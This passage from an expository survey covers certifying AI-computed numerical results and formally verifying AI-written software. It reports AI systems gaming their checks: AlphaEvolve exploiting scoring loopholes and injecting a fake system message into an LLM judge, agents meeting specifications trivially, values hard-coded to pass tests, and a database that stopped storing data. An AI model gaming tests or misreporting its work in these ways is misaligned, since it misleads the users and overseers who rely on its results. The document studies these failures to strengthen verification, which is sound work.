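Yang is the only author and works for the company developing the system, which the paper acknowledges as a significant conflict of interest. The 1.5% is also a rough figure. Two failures in 134 cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 5% even if the cases were a random sample. They were not, since Yang used 12 of them to design the checks and wrote another 50 to probe the system's limits.

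The other 72 cases are better evidence. They came from 12 outside scientists, and a coordinator with no ties to the company collected them before the system ran any. The system succeeded on 89% of them with the Judge and 53% without it. Of the eight cases that failed with the Judge, only one gave a wrong answer, while the Judge rejected five and two ran out of memory.

Like the MOOSE checks, this method depends on a correct statement of the problem, which here is written by a language model. In 20 cases designed to cause mistakes, the model wrote wrong equations four times. The paper says in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught 75%. If the Judge misses a wrong equation, the error bound that comes with the answer applies to a different problem.

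### Repairing formulas that lose accuracy

A program can solve the right equation on a fine mesh and still lose accuracy because of how one formula is written. For example, 1 − cos u is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ when u is 10⁻⁹, but double precision rounds cos u to 1, so the computed result is 0. The formula 2 sin²(u/2) is mathematically identical and gives the correct value, because it avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

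Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, tested whether language models can make such repairs. They built 2,037 inaccurate expressions by nesting known formulas inside one another, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. Herbie, a conventional tool that searches for better formulas, improved 93.7% of the expressions. The four language models together improved 67.2%, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, improved about 45%.

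The models were most useful where Herbie failed. Of the 129 expressions that Herbie could not improve, at least one model improved 79. Improving these often required a textbook identity missing from Herbie's rules. In one expression containing 1 − cos u, Opus used the identity above and reduced the average error from 4.5 bits to 2.6, while Herbie's approximation increased it to 15.3.

The main danger is that a model may change what the formula computes. Nguyen and colleagues report that this happened in over 46% of cases. In about 16% of its first-round rewrites, Opus removed every condition from a formula that was supposed to handle some ranges of input differently from others. Users might not notice, because the new formula may be correct for most inputs.

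The 46% may be somewhat too high. To decide whether two formulas were equivalent, the researchers mostly compared their values at sample points in double precision, and recalculated with 50 digits only when the difference was small. But a good repair should give a different value from the original in double precision. At u = 10⁻⁹, for example, the original gives 0 and the repaired formula does not, even though the two are mathematically equivalent.

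A user can avoid this problem by evaluating both formulas with many extra digits at every test point, including points on either side of each condition's threshold. Equivalent formulas will then give closely matching values, so any large difference means the rewrite has changed the calculation.

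## Certifying a single computed answer

Someone who needs one answer, such as the deflection of a particular beam, does not need to know how the program behaves on other inputs. Checking the answer involves only the problem and the answer, not the program or AI system that produced it.

The mathematician Rump (2010) explains the principle behind such checks in a long review. Someone first proves a theorem that the true solution lies within a stated distance of the candidate if certain conditions hold. A computer then confirms the conditions for the case at hand. A sound check never certifies a bad answer, but it can reject a good one, so a failed check doesn't show whether the candidate is accurate.

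### A bound from the residual

As (2, 0) showed for the nearly parallel lines, a small residual certifies an answer only together with a limit on the problem's sensitivity. Suppose x is the exact solution of Ax = b and x̂ is the candidate. Then A(x − x̂) = b − Ax̂, so

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ · ‖b − Ax̂‖

The residual takes only about n² operations, as *Method for Verifying Solutions of Sparse Linear Systems with General Coefficients* (2024) notes, so the hard part is limiting ‖A⁻¹‖. An approximate inverse B is enough. Let E = I − AB and r = ‖E‖. If r is below 1, the series I + E + E² + … converges to the inverse of I − E, which is AB. The norm of this inverse is at most 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r). Since A⁻¹ equals B times the inverse of AB, ‖A⁻¹‖ is at most ‖B‖/(1 − r), and so

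‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖B‖ · ‖b − Ax̂‖ / (1 − r)

Nobody has to trust the program that computed B, because a poor B makes r too large or the bound too loose but cannot make the bound false.

For the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001, the exact inverse has rows (10,001, −10,000) and (−10,000, 10,000). If we use this inverse as B and measure vectors by their largest absolute entry, ‖B‖ is 20,001 and r is 0. The candidate (2, 0) has a residual of 0.0001, so the bound on its error is about 2, and its true error is 1. The bound therefore can't certify (2, 0) for a user who needs x and y to within 0.001, although (2, 0) passed the earlier test with a residual tolerance of 0.001.

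The inverse has to be fairly accurate. If the entry 10,001 is too large by 0.1, r is 0.1 and the bound rises to 2.2. If we round the entry to 10,000, an error of only 0.01%, r becomes 1 and the method gives no bound.

A good answer can also get a loose bound. The candidate (1.00001, 1.00001) is off by only 0.00001, but its residual is about 0.00002, so the bound is 0.4, or 40,000 times the true error. The formula multiplies two norms, which assumes that the residual points in the worst possible direction. We can do better by multiplying the residual by B before taking the norm:

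‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖ / (1 − ‖I − BA‖)

provided that ‖I − BA‖ is below 1. With the exact inverse, this gives 0.00001 for the good candidate and 1 for (2, 0), the true error in both cases. So a loose bound is a reason to try a sharper check before rejecting an answer.

Certifying a solution this way takes about six times as many multiplications as finding it, but the same B works for every right-hand side. Computing B takes about n³ multiplications and forming AB takes another n³, while elimination takes n³/3.

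### Enclosing the checker's own rounding

These bounds assume that the checker calculates exactly. A real checker rounds too, and its rounding can hide the error. In half precision, the two equations become identical, and the residual of (2, 0) comes out as exactly 0. A checker that computed the residual in half precision would report an error of 0, however accurately it computed ‖B‖ and r.

Repeating a calculation with more digits is not a proof either. Rump gives the expression

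21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b)

with a = 77,617 and b = 33,096. Single, double and extended precision all give about 1.1726, but the true value is about −0.8274. For these numbers a² = 5.5b² + 1, so the first four terms add up to exactly −2. In all three formats, rounding turns this −2 into 0.

Interval arithmetic prevents such mistakes. To add the ranges [a, b] and [c, d], the computer rounds a + c down and b + d up. To subtract the second range from the first, it rounds a − d down and b − c up. As Kearfott (2018) explains, each result then contains the exact range, even though its end points are approximate. In double precision, Rump's expression would give a range more than 10,000 wide. That range would be useless as an answer, but a reader would see from its width that the value had not been computed accurately.

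Replacing every number in a program with a range often gives useless results, even for well-behaved problems. Interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of the same number as unrelated, so if x lies in [1, 2], it evaluates x − x as [−1, 1] instead of 0. The width of the result also depends on the formula. The equation x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0 has a root near −10⁻⁸. Rump shows that the usual quadratic formula, evaluated with intervals, puts this root between −1.491 × 10⁻⁸ and −0.745 × 10⁻⁸, while a rearranged formula gives a narrow range. A wide range therefore does not prove that the problem itself is sensitive.

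The usual remedy is to find the answer with ordinary arithmetic and use intervals only to check it. *A posteriori error estimation for the non-self-consistent Kohn-Sham equations* (2020) does this for the energies of electrons in silicon, recomputing only the residual with intervals. The resulting error bound covers both rounding errors and any error left because the solver stopped early. For larger electronic calculations, *An a posteriori verification method for generalized real-symmetric eigenvalue problems* (2019) multiplies matrices of intervals using standard fast routines. This works only if the user can control the direction of rounding in those routines, and a user would have to confirm this for any new routine, including one written by AI.

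### Certifying a wave found by a neural network

Interval arithmetic can also check solutions of differential equations. In *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) trained neural networks to satisfy the equation for water waves that travel without changing shape. The networks reproduced three classical families of waves and also produced steep waves that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had computed before.

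The researchers wrote one of the new waves as an explicit finite formula, so the later steps did not use the network. Because the residual could be large between grid points, their interval calculation bounds it there too, along with the errors from rounding and from using a finite number of frequencies. This gives a proved limit on the residual along the whole wave, close to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. They used Lean to check the reasoning from the interval bounds to the final statement, but not the interval calculation itself. A language model helped them write both parts, but a mistake by the model could not make a false bound pass unless the interval software or Lean was also at fault.

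The wave certificate bounds the residual but not the distance from the computed wave to an exact one. For linear equations, B provides the bound on sensitivity needed to get from the residual to that distance. The wave certificate includes no comparable bound, and Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that proving an exact wave exists nearby would take a further argument.

Rump gives an example where the difference matters. An equation for the temperature of a heated metal band has exactly one nonzero solution with a certain symmetry, and theory rules out lopsided positive solutions. Rump replaced the equation with a finite set of equations on a grid of 64 by 32 intervals and certified narrow bounds on a solution of those. The certified solution is lopsided, so it cannot be close to the true temperature. The certificate is correct for the grid equations, but using it to determine how hot the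 band gets would be a false acceptance.

### Exact certificates

Some answers come with a certificate that a program can check in exact arithmetic, so there is no rounding error to bound. AlphaEvolve's table of coefficients for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices is one such certificate. Another common kind proves that no better answer exists.

Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y chairs a day and earns $300 per table and $200 per chair. It can make at most four items in total, so x + y ≤ 4, and at most three tables, so x ≤ 3. A solver recommends three tables and one chair, for $1,100. To prove that no plan earns more, double the first condition and add the second:

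3x + 2y ≤ 2 × 4 + 3 = 11

Optimizers call the multipliers, 2 and 1, a dual solution. Every problem with a linear goal and linear conditions has such multipliers if it has a best plan. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a large computation.

A floating-point solver might return 1.9999999 instead of 2. The combined condition would then limit slightly less than 2y, so it would not quite prove the claim. Rounding the multiplier up to 2.0001 repairs the proof because x and y cannot be negative. The proved limit becomes $1,100.04, which is slightly weaker but valid.

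### How AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring programs

An AI search is unusually likely to exploit flaws in its checker, because it tries thousands of candidates and keeps whichever scores best. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025) and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the scoring program instead of genuine solutions.

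On the first problem the mathematicians tried, the score depended on integrals of a function that AlphaEvolve proposed. A computer usually estimates an integral from a finite number of samples, which can miss what happens between them. For example, sin²(10πx) is 0 at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but its average is 1/2. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score. The mathematicians say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, as they did successfully on similar problems. A program can integrate these as finite sums, which leaves no gaps between samples to exploit.

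Another scoring program accepted an impossible result because it joined correct points with straight lines that passed below the true minimum. The problem was to find the smallest possible fraction of node triples in a network that are all linked to each other, for every possible fraction of node pairs that are linked. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. The program plotted the two fractions for each network as a point, joined the points with straight lines, and gave higher scores to smaller areas under the lines. The resulting area was smaller than the proven minimum.

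Two large networks illustrate the mistake. One has 50% of the possible links and no triangles, and the other has 66.7% of the links and 22.2% of the possible triangles. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 58.3% of the links and 11.1% of the triangles. No such network can exist, because the true minimum at 58.3% of the links is 11.9% of the triangles. AlphaEvolve had placed its points to gain as much as possible from such gaps between the line and the true minimum.

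Georgiev and colleagues fixed the program using two facts: removing links never adds triangles, and adding links raises the share of triangles by at most three times as much as the share of links. The new program therefore draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. With only the two networks above, this gives 22.2% at the halfway point, which is far above the minimum but certainly achievable. With this conservative scoring, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. The original mistake was easy to notice because mathematicians already knew that curve, but on an open problem the same score could have been mistaken for a discovery.

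A search will also use all the room that a tolerance leaves. When asked to stack blocks as far as possible over the edge of a table, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that stayed exactly two tolerances inside the tipping limit. This was harmless because the scoring program's tolerance made the limit stricter. If the tolerance had relaxed the limit instead, the same fine-tuning could have produced a stack that falls.

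In other problems, the mathematicians closed such loopholes in advance. When they looked for seven cylinders that all touch each other, nearly parallel cylinders could have passed the test because of rounding errors, so they required the cylinders to touch within a cube of side 100. In a problem about points that form convex polygons, the program rejected any arrangement with two points very close together or three almost in a line. Another problem involved counting how many points lie on given lines. Floating-point arithmetic cannot reliably decide whether a point is on a line, so they used points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the test exact but excluded some arrangements.

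A rigorous score usually shows a smaller gain than an estimate does. In one problem, the gowas to find the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. The scoring program divided the solid into small cells, moved it in tiny steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best solid at 1.84 but can prove only that it is at least 1.81. Even 1.81 is larger than the estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

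Some of their results lack such a proof. They looked for sets of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as over the whole sphere, and accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸. They call these sets candidates and leave to future work the proof that exact solutions exist nearby. The arrangement of 593 touching spheres also began as an approximation, with a total error below 10⁻²⁰, but they could use simple theorems to turn it into an exact arrangement. Without such a theorem, a very small error does not certify that a solution exists.

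A scoring program that relies on a language model can be exploited in another way. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to find a $110 prize by questioning three guards, some of whom might lie. A cheap language model played the guards. AlphaEvolve quickly found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the model misunderstood the complicated questions. After more rounds, AlphaEvolve produced a fake system message instructing the guard to tell the truth, which broke the rules of the puzzle but earned the full $110.

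### NeuralCert

*NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026) separates the search from the proof. A neural network or another optimizer searches for a promising function. A separate program, the certifier, rebuilds the function in an exact form and writes a certificate containing the claimed bound and the data needed to recompute it. A small verifier then recomputes the bound from the certificate alone. The three parts share no routines for numerical evaluation.

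Roeling mainly used NeuralCert to study gaps between prime numbers. An existing theorem turns lower bounds on a number called M_k into statements about primes. If M_k is above 8 for some k, infinitely many groups of three primes fit within a fixed distance, and a smaller k generally gives a shorter distance. Every suitable function gives a lower bound on M_k, so the task is to find a function that gives a high bound and to calculate that bound correctly.

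An early neural search near k = 3,600 found a function with a computed value above 8. The value held steady on finer grids, a check engineers use on simulations, and stayed below the proven upper limit of about 8.19 for that k. But when Roeling tried to reconstruct the function exactly, the result failed. The optimizer had produced a sharp spike that exploited an inconsistency in the numerical integration.

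For smaller k, the certifier turns the function into polynomials with rational coefficients. The bound is then an exact fraction, which the certifier computes from two very large integers. It finds each integer's remainders after division by many different primes, which requires only small numbers. Once the product of the primes is more than twice the integer's largest possible size, the remainders determine the integer. For example, if an integer between −50 and 50 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and 3 when divided by 17, it must be 37. At k = 25, this method certified a bound of 3.3221511, compared with 3.3221426 in earlier work. The gain is tiny, but it can't be a rounding error because the arithmetic is exact.

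The strongest results about primes came from functions of the form 1/(c + (k − 1)t), not from the neural network. Mathematicians had already tried these functions, but Roeling found a way to evaluate them rigorously with Arb, a library for interval arithmetic. This proved that M_k is at least 8.000064869 for k = 3,655. It follows that infinitely many groups of three primes span at most 33,118, about a twelfth of the previous record. Because the bound exceeds 8 by less than 0.0001, an ordinary numerical estimate would have been weak evidence.

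NeuralCert can also prove that a function stays nonnegative over an infinite range, which no number of sample points can do. Roeling used this for a problem about functions that equal their own Fourier transform, which splits a function into frequencies. The question is how close to the origin the last change of sign can be. The neural search reached equations with condition numbers of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, where double precision guarantees no correct digits, and its results failed when checked with more digits.

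A search based on linear programming then found a polynomial of degree 38. In the certificate, this polynomial is a product of squares, which cannot be negative, and one other factor. An exact algebraic procedure called a Sturm chain shows that this factor has no roots beyond a certain point, so its sign never changes there. The certified distance is 0.5725887, compared with a published value of 0.57299.

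Georgiev and colleagues had studied the square of the same distance. One of AlphaEvolve's functions gave 0.32786, which matches the square of Roeling's certified figure to five decimal places. They also list a better value, 0.3216, from a more complicated function. An exact check like Roeling's could confirm or reject that value.

Roeling used Claude to write and debug code, but the final check does not call any language model. Users must still trust the formulas in the verifier, the software it runs on and the theorem that connects M_k to primes. Roeling notes that a proof in Lean would give a stronger guarantee. He also notes that the certificates do not show that the functions are the best possible.

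### What resists certification

Long simulations of chaotic systems are hard to certify because small errors grow exponentially. For instance, repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x) doubles a small error at each step on average, so an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 after 53 steps. Starting with 32 correct digits only postpones this to about step 106. Rigorous programs such as Fabian Immler's verified solver for differential equations can compute bounds guaranteed to contain a chaotic system's path, but the bounds eventually become too wide to be useful. Mathematicians have still used floating-point calculations to prove that the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air currents, are chaotic.

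For very large problems, the certificate can be too big to store. An engineering model with a million unknowns may have only a few nonzero coefficients in each equation, but the inverse of its matrix usually has hardly any zeros. Storing this inverse, B, would take 10¹² numbers, or 8 terabytes in double precision. *Method for Verifying Solutions of Sparse Linear Systems with General Coefficients* avoids computing B by factoring the matrix and using the factors to bound the norm of the inverse. This can still take a lot of memory and computation, because a stable factorization may turn many zeros into nonzero entries. The check can also fail if the matrix is ill conditioned.

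Rounding prevents interval methods from answering some questions. As Rump explains, they can prove that a matrix has an inverse, but generally not that it has none. Every matrix without an inverse has invertible matrices arbitrarily close to it, so no range of nonzero width can exclude them all. If the entries are integers, exact methods can sometimes settle the question.

Often the hardest claim to certify is that nothing better exists. In the workshop example, two multipliers were enough to prove this, but many problems have no known certificate that short. Rump, in *Mathematically Rigorous Global Optimization in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, identifies the main difficulty as proving that a region contains no solution. A program can divide the search space into boxes and use intervals to rule them out one by one. But dividing the range of each of 20 variables into ten parts gives 10²⁰ boxes,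 so the program has to exclude large groups of them at once to finish.

AlphaEvolve's results show the same imbalance. The positions of the 593 touching spheres prove that 593 is possible, but they do not rule out 594. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve found tilings with the fewest possible tiles for every tested grid whose side length was a perfect square. Anyone can check such a tiling by counting tiles and uncovered squares. AlphaEvolve did not prove that no tiling uses fewer tiles, which would take an argument that covers every possible arrangement.

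## Proving that AI-written software meets its specification

A certificate confirms one answer at a time. When a program will run on millions of unseen inputs, its users may prefer a proof that the program itself meets its specification. Formal verification means writing such a proof in a form that a computer can check. It used to take experts months or years, but AI systems have recently done some of this work in days or hours.

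### A proof of binary search, step by step

Binary search finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. The input is a list of n numbers in ascending order, a[0] to a[n − 1], and a target t.

The first step is to write a formal specification, a requirement precise enough for a computer to check a program against it. For example, if a program searches a list a for a value t, the specification can require the caller to supply the list in ascending order and the program to return a position i with a[i] = t, or −1 if t is not in the list.

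The second step is to write the program:

```
lo = 0,  hi = n
while lo < hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < t:        lo = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > t:   hi = mid
    else:                 return mid
return -1
```

The third step is to state a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true through every pass of the loop, as Turing did for his factorial program. Here, every item before position lo is smaller than t, and every item from position hi onward is larger than t.

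Verification software then works out the proof obligations, a set of smaller statements that together imply the specification:

- The invariant holds at the start, because there are no items before position 0 or from position n onward.
- Each pass preserves it. If a[mid] is smaller than t, so is everything before it, because the list is in ascending order. Moving lo to mid + 1 is therefore safe, and the same reasoning applies to hi.
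- The program only looks at positions that exist, because mid is at least lo and less than hi.
- If the loop ends without finding t, lo equals hi. Every item is then smaller or larger than t, so −1 is correct.
- The loop does end, because hi − lo gets smaller on every pass. It falls by at least half, so a list of 1,000 items takes at most ten passes.

An automatic solver can usually prove obligations as simple as these. For harder ones, a person or an AI system writes a proof and a proof assistant checks it. When no proof can be found, the code often has a bug. For example, if someone writes lo = mid instead of lo = mid + 1, the last obligation fails. With lo = 3 and hi = 4, mid is 3, so lo may never change and the program may run forever.

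The last step is to compile the program into machine instructions. The proof still applies only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes. Whole numbers in mathematics have no upper limit, but a signed 32-bit integer stops at 2,147,483,647. In a binary search of 1.5 billion items, lo + hi can exceed this limit and wrap around to a negative number, so the program looks for an item that does not exist. Computing mid as lo + (hi − lo)/2 avoids the problem, but a proof would reveal the overflow only if it used the machine's arithmetic. Proofs about floating-point programs must also bound the rounding errors.

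### Why "sorted" is not enough

A specification for sorting might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that replaces every number with 0 would satisfy it. Requiring the output to have the same length and contain the same values is still not enough, because a program could then turn (3, 1, 3) into (1, 1, 3). The specification must require the output to be a permutation of the input, so that every value appears equally often in both.

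The F* project's *On Abstraction & Rubrics* describes several sorting programs that AI agents wrote in F*, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The agents proved that each program's output is sorted and is a permutation of its input, and they also proved limits on the number of comparisons. At first, a reviewer had to read each program to check that it counted every comparison. The project then wrote a shared specification in which a sorting program can compare two items only by calling a supplied function that adds one to a counter, and the counter can never go down. A reviewer can now rely on the count without reading the program.

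The proved limits for 1,000 items are 499,500 comparisons for insertion sort and 44,000 for merge sort. The merge sort limit is correct but loose, since standard merge sort never needs more than 8,977. Quicksort has the same proved limit as insertion sort, so this specification cannot be used to tell them apart. Agents have sometimes written insertion sort and labeled it quicksort, which is a problem for anyone who wants quicksort for its typical speed. The project's only remedy is ordinary code review.

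### Verified software before AI

Two projects from the 2000s showed that experts could verify software of practical size, though with great effort. One was CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C. Its main theorem, given in Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, is that if the source program never does anything undefined, such as reading outside an array, and CompCert produces machine code for it, that code behaves as the source program should. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem and so count as verified, "although useless".

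CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq (now Rocq), of which 76% were proof. The programs it compiled ran about 12% slower than those compiled by GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimization level. Leroy left the search that assigns variables to the processor's registers unproved, and instead proved a small checker that rejects any bad assignment. Users of the original version still had to trust the formal descriptions of C and the processor, a few unverified parts such as the parser, and Coq itself.

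The other project was seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that the C code does what its specification requires for every input. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that the work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Almost half of that time went into research and tools that later projects could reuse. Early use of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. The original proof assumed that the C compiler and the hardware were correct.

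### Three projects from 2026

AI systems have verified textbook algorithms, distributed databases and short Python functions. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team had agents implement much of a standard algorithms textbook in F* and Pulse, its extension for programs that modify memory. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes distributed databases together with their proofs. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) translated AI-written Python into a language that automatic provers can handle.

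| Work | Tasks | Success | Cost | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy | 52 algorithms and data structures, chosen by the agent | Checked proofs for all 52, but of properties that vary in strength | About a month of part-time supervision | Gave feedback in plain English; wrote no code, specifications or proofs |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 7 specifications for distributed databases | 20 of 21 runs, covering all 7 | $106 and 6.9 hours per specification, on average | Wrote six of the specifications in a few days |
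| Danial and Khan | 10 short Python functions | 9 of 10 | Up to ten attempts per function | Chose the functions |

The success rates are not comparable, because the tasks differ and so does the person or system that decided what to prove.

Swamy's agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, produced more than 100,000 lines, including roughly 5,000 lines of specification for people to review. The last of the 52 algorithms is the camera-placement method described earlier, which now has a machine-checked proof of its guarantee. Swamy does not give the cost in dollars.

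Most of the human work went into strengthening specifications. One example was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network. The agent's first proof showed little more than that the distance from the starting point to itself is at most zero. A later version proved that no reported distance exceeds the true one, but a program could satisfy that by reporting zero everywhere. In another version, the agent added a pointless check at the end of the program, and the AI reviewers missed it. Swamy gave feedback about a dozen times before the agent proved that every distance is correct, that the program always finishes, and that it takes at most a stated number of counted steps.

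Other entries may still be weak. In an AI-compiled catalog of the results, the entry for Kruskal's algorithm lists a proof that the output is a forest, meaning a set of links with no loops. The algorithm is supposed to connect a network using links with the lowest total weight, but an output with no links is also a forest. Swamy warns that the quality of the specifications is "highly variable" and that experts still need to review them.

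### Writing the program and proof together

Agarwal and colleagues worked on key-value stores, databases that keep copies of data on several machines. A typical specification requires that users who save a change always see it afterward, whichever machine answers. Passing tests is weak evidence that a store meets this requirement, because messages between machines can arrive in too many different orders to test them all.

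The IDS system builds the program and proof in small steps. Rocq can check an unfinished proof with some parts marked as gaps, so the agent learns early whether a design might work. If the agent gets stuck, a second agent suggests an intermediate result to prove or starts again with a new design. For one specification, the first design kept all of a machine's data in a single object, so every step of the proof had to consider all of it. IDS went back and gave each key its own small table, which split the proof into easy cases. It finished in 10 hours for $148, whereas experts had needed 9 to 12 months to verify a database against the same specification.

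Two ordinary coding agents were given the same prompt and budget. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 5 of 21 runs, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 succeeded in 7 of 21. Newer models might do better without the extra machinery. Rocq's detailed error messages were especially important to IDS. When the researchers reduced them to "accepted" or "rejected", IDS succeeded in at most one of three runs on any specification.

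Because a checked proof was not enough on its own, the researchers also used a fixed script to look for unproved assumptions and for programs that met the specification only trivially. Without this audit, only 7 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof. Nine left gaps or unproved assumptions, and five met the specification only trivially. In one of these, the database rejected every request to save data, so its guarantees about saved data held only because there was none.

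The seven specifications do not cover everything a commercial database needs, such as adding machines while it runs or recovering from faults. Users must also trust the software that turns Rocq code into a running program.

TrustedCode succeeded in nine out of ten cases, failing only on bubble sort, an elementary sorting method. This result is weaker than it appears because the model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the specifications as well as the proofs. Danial and Khan found that it used the simplest specification when it could not prove a complex one. The proofs also apply only to the translated program, and nothing guarantees that the Python original behaves the same way.

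### Larger programs

Agents have also verified much larger pieces of software. Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove that one stage of an existing compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Claude wrote about 6,000 lines of proof in 94.5 hours. Experts had taken several months to write a proof for a similar stage, but Claude could use that proof as a template. Paraskevopoulou wrote none of the new proof but chose the order of work and explained the reasoning when Claude got stuck. According to the F* project's *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, agents also wrote a verified garbage collector for the programming language OCaml. A garbage collector reclaims memory that a program no longer uses, and the proofs for this one run to more than 100,000 lines.

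The largest such effort covers 123 open-source libraries. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A compiler bug cannot undermine them because they concern the compiled code. But they establish less than the proofs for CompCert or seL4, because a library can be secure and still compute the wrong answer.

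### Checking up to a limit

Bounded model checking is a less demanding alternative to a full proof. A program examines every possible behavior up to a fixed number of steps or a fixed input size. It finds any violation within that limit and usually shows how the violation happens, but it guarantees nothing beyond the limit. For example, checking binary search on every list of up to ten small numbers would catch the lo = mid bug but not the overflow, which needs a list of more than a billion items.

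A search with a step limit can still cover every state a system can reach. *Formal*, a checking tool built on Lean, includes the puzzle of measuring four liters with a three-liter jug and a five-liter jug. The tool explores every sequence of up to ten fillings, emptyings and pourings and finds 16 states, none of which overfills a jug. All 16 appear within seven steps, and further steps only lead back to them, so the search amounts to a full proof that no sequence of any length overfills a jug. But most real systems have far too many states to search completely.

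Some tools combine the two methods. Veil, built on Lean at the National University of Singapore, gives a counterexample when a property fails and can produce a proof when it holds. Its developers used it to prove that Rabia, a protocol for getting machines to agree on a result, works for any number of machines. They also found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia that two other tools had missed.

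### Finding bugs by attempting a proof

Attempting a proof can expose bugs even if it never establishes that the program is correct. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had written formal models of the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents. Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which operations run.

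Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but explain why the exercise did not prove the toolkit correct. Claude read the code and wrote its own description of it, and any proof applies only to that description. If Claude left out an error path, the proof would not cover it. Tolmach and Klaus cite tests in which leading models' TLA+ descriptions of real systems were nearly always valid TLA+ but scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. In one test, Claude was asked to describe a particular implementation of the Raft protocol and essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper.

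An inaccurate model of a program does much less harm in bug finding than in a proof of correctness. Running the real program can confirm a suspected bug, so a mistake in the model usually only wastes time. But running the program can't confirm that no bugs remain. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which catches some mismatches but does not prove that the two are equivalent.

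### The case for a verified software stack

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, wants proofs to become a normal part of software development. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura argues that neither human review nor a fixed set of tests is enough for AI-written code. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile real programs, but it contained values hard-coded just to pass tests, and nobody had proved it correct.

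The alternative is a machine-checked proof. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura told Lorica (2026) that Lean users can run a proof through several independent checkers. Because AI has made proofs much easier to produce, de Moura proposes rebuilding the most widely used software with proofs, starting with cryptography, compression, databases and compilers. Programs built on these components could then rely on their guarantees.

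Microsoft is using Lean to verify new code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, as it explains in *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. Claude converted the compression library zlib to Lean in about a week, with 32,000 lines of proof, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026). The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for inputs smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). A program that copied its input without compressing it would also satisfy this theorem. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which is some evidence that it meets requirements the theorem doesn't cover, such as compressing the data.

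The main objection is that someone still has to write the specification, and few people can do this well. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, its designers must decide which operations cannot be interrupted, whether the program can run out of memory, and in what order items should come out. Swamy and Agarwal and colleagues also consider specifications a major unsolved problem. Both sides have a commercial interest, since de Moura leads Lean's development and Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification.

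De Moura agrees that specification will become the central engineering skill but offers a shortcut, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For binary search, the slow program would look at every item in turn. An AI system then has to prove that the two programs always give the same result.

The history of seL4 suggests that writing a specification used to take less work than the proof. Its developers spent about four person-months on the most abstract specification and about two person-years on a prototype that settled the design, compared with about 20 person-years on the proof. AI has greatly reduced the human work of proof. Writing specifications may now take most of the human time in a project like that of Agarwal and colleagues, but six specifications took only a few days, far less than experts used to spend on one proof.

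De Moura's shortcut is most convincing for sorting, file formats and cryptographic standards, where people already agree on the right answer. It helps less when nobody has thought to state a requirement. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed its tests, and a proof would have exposed the problem only if the specification had required the data to be stored.

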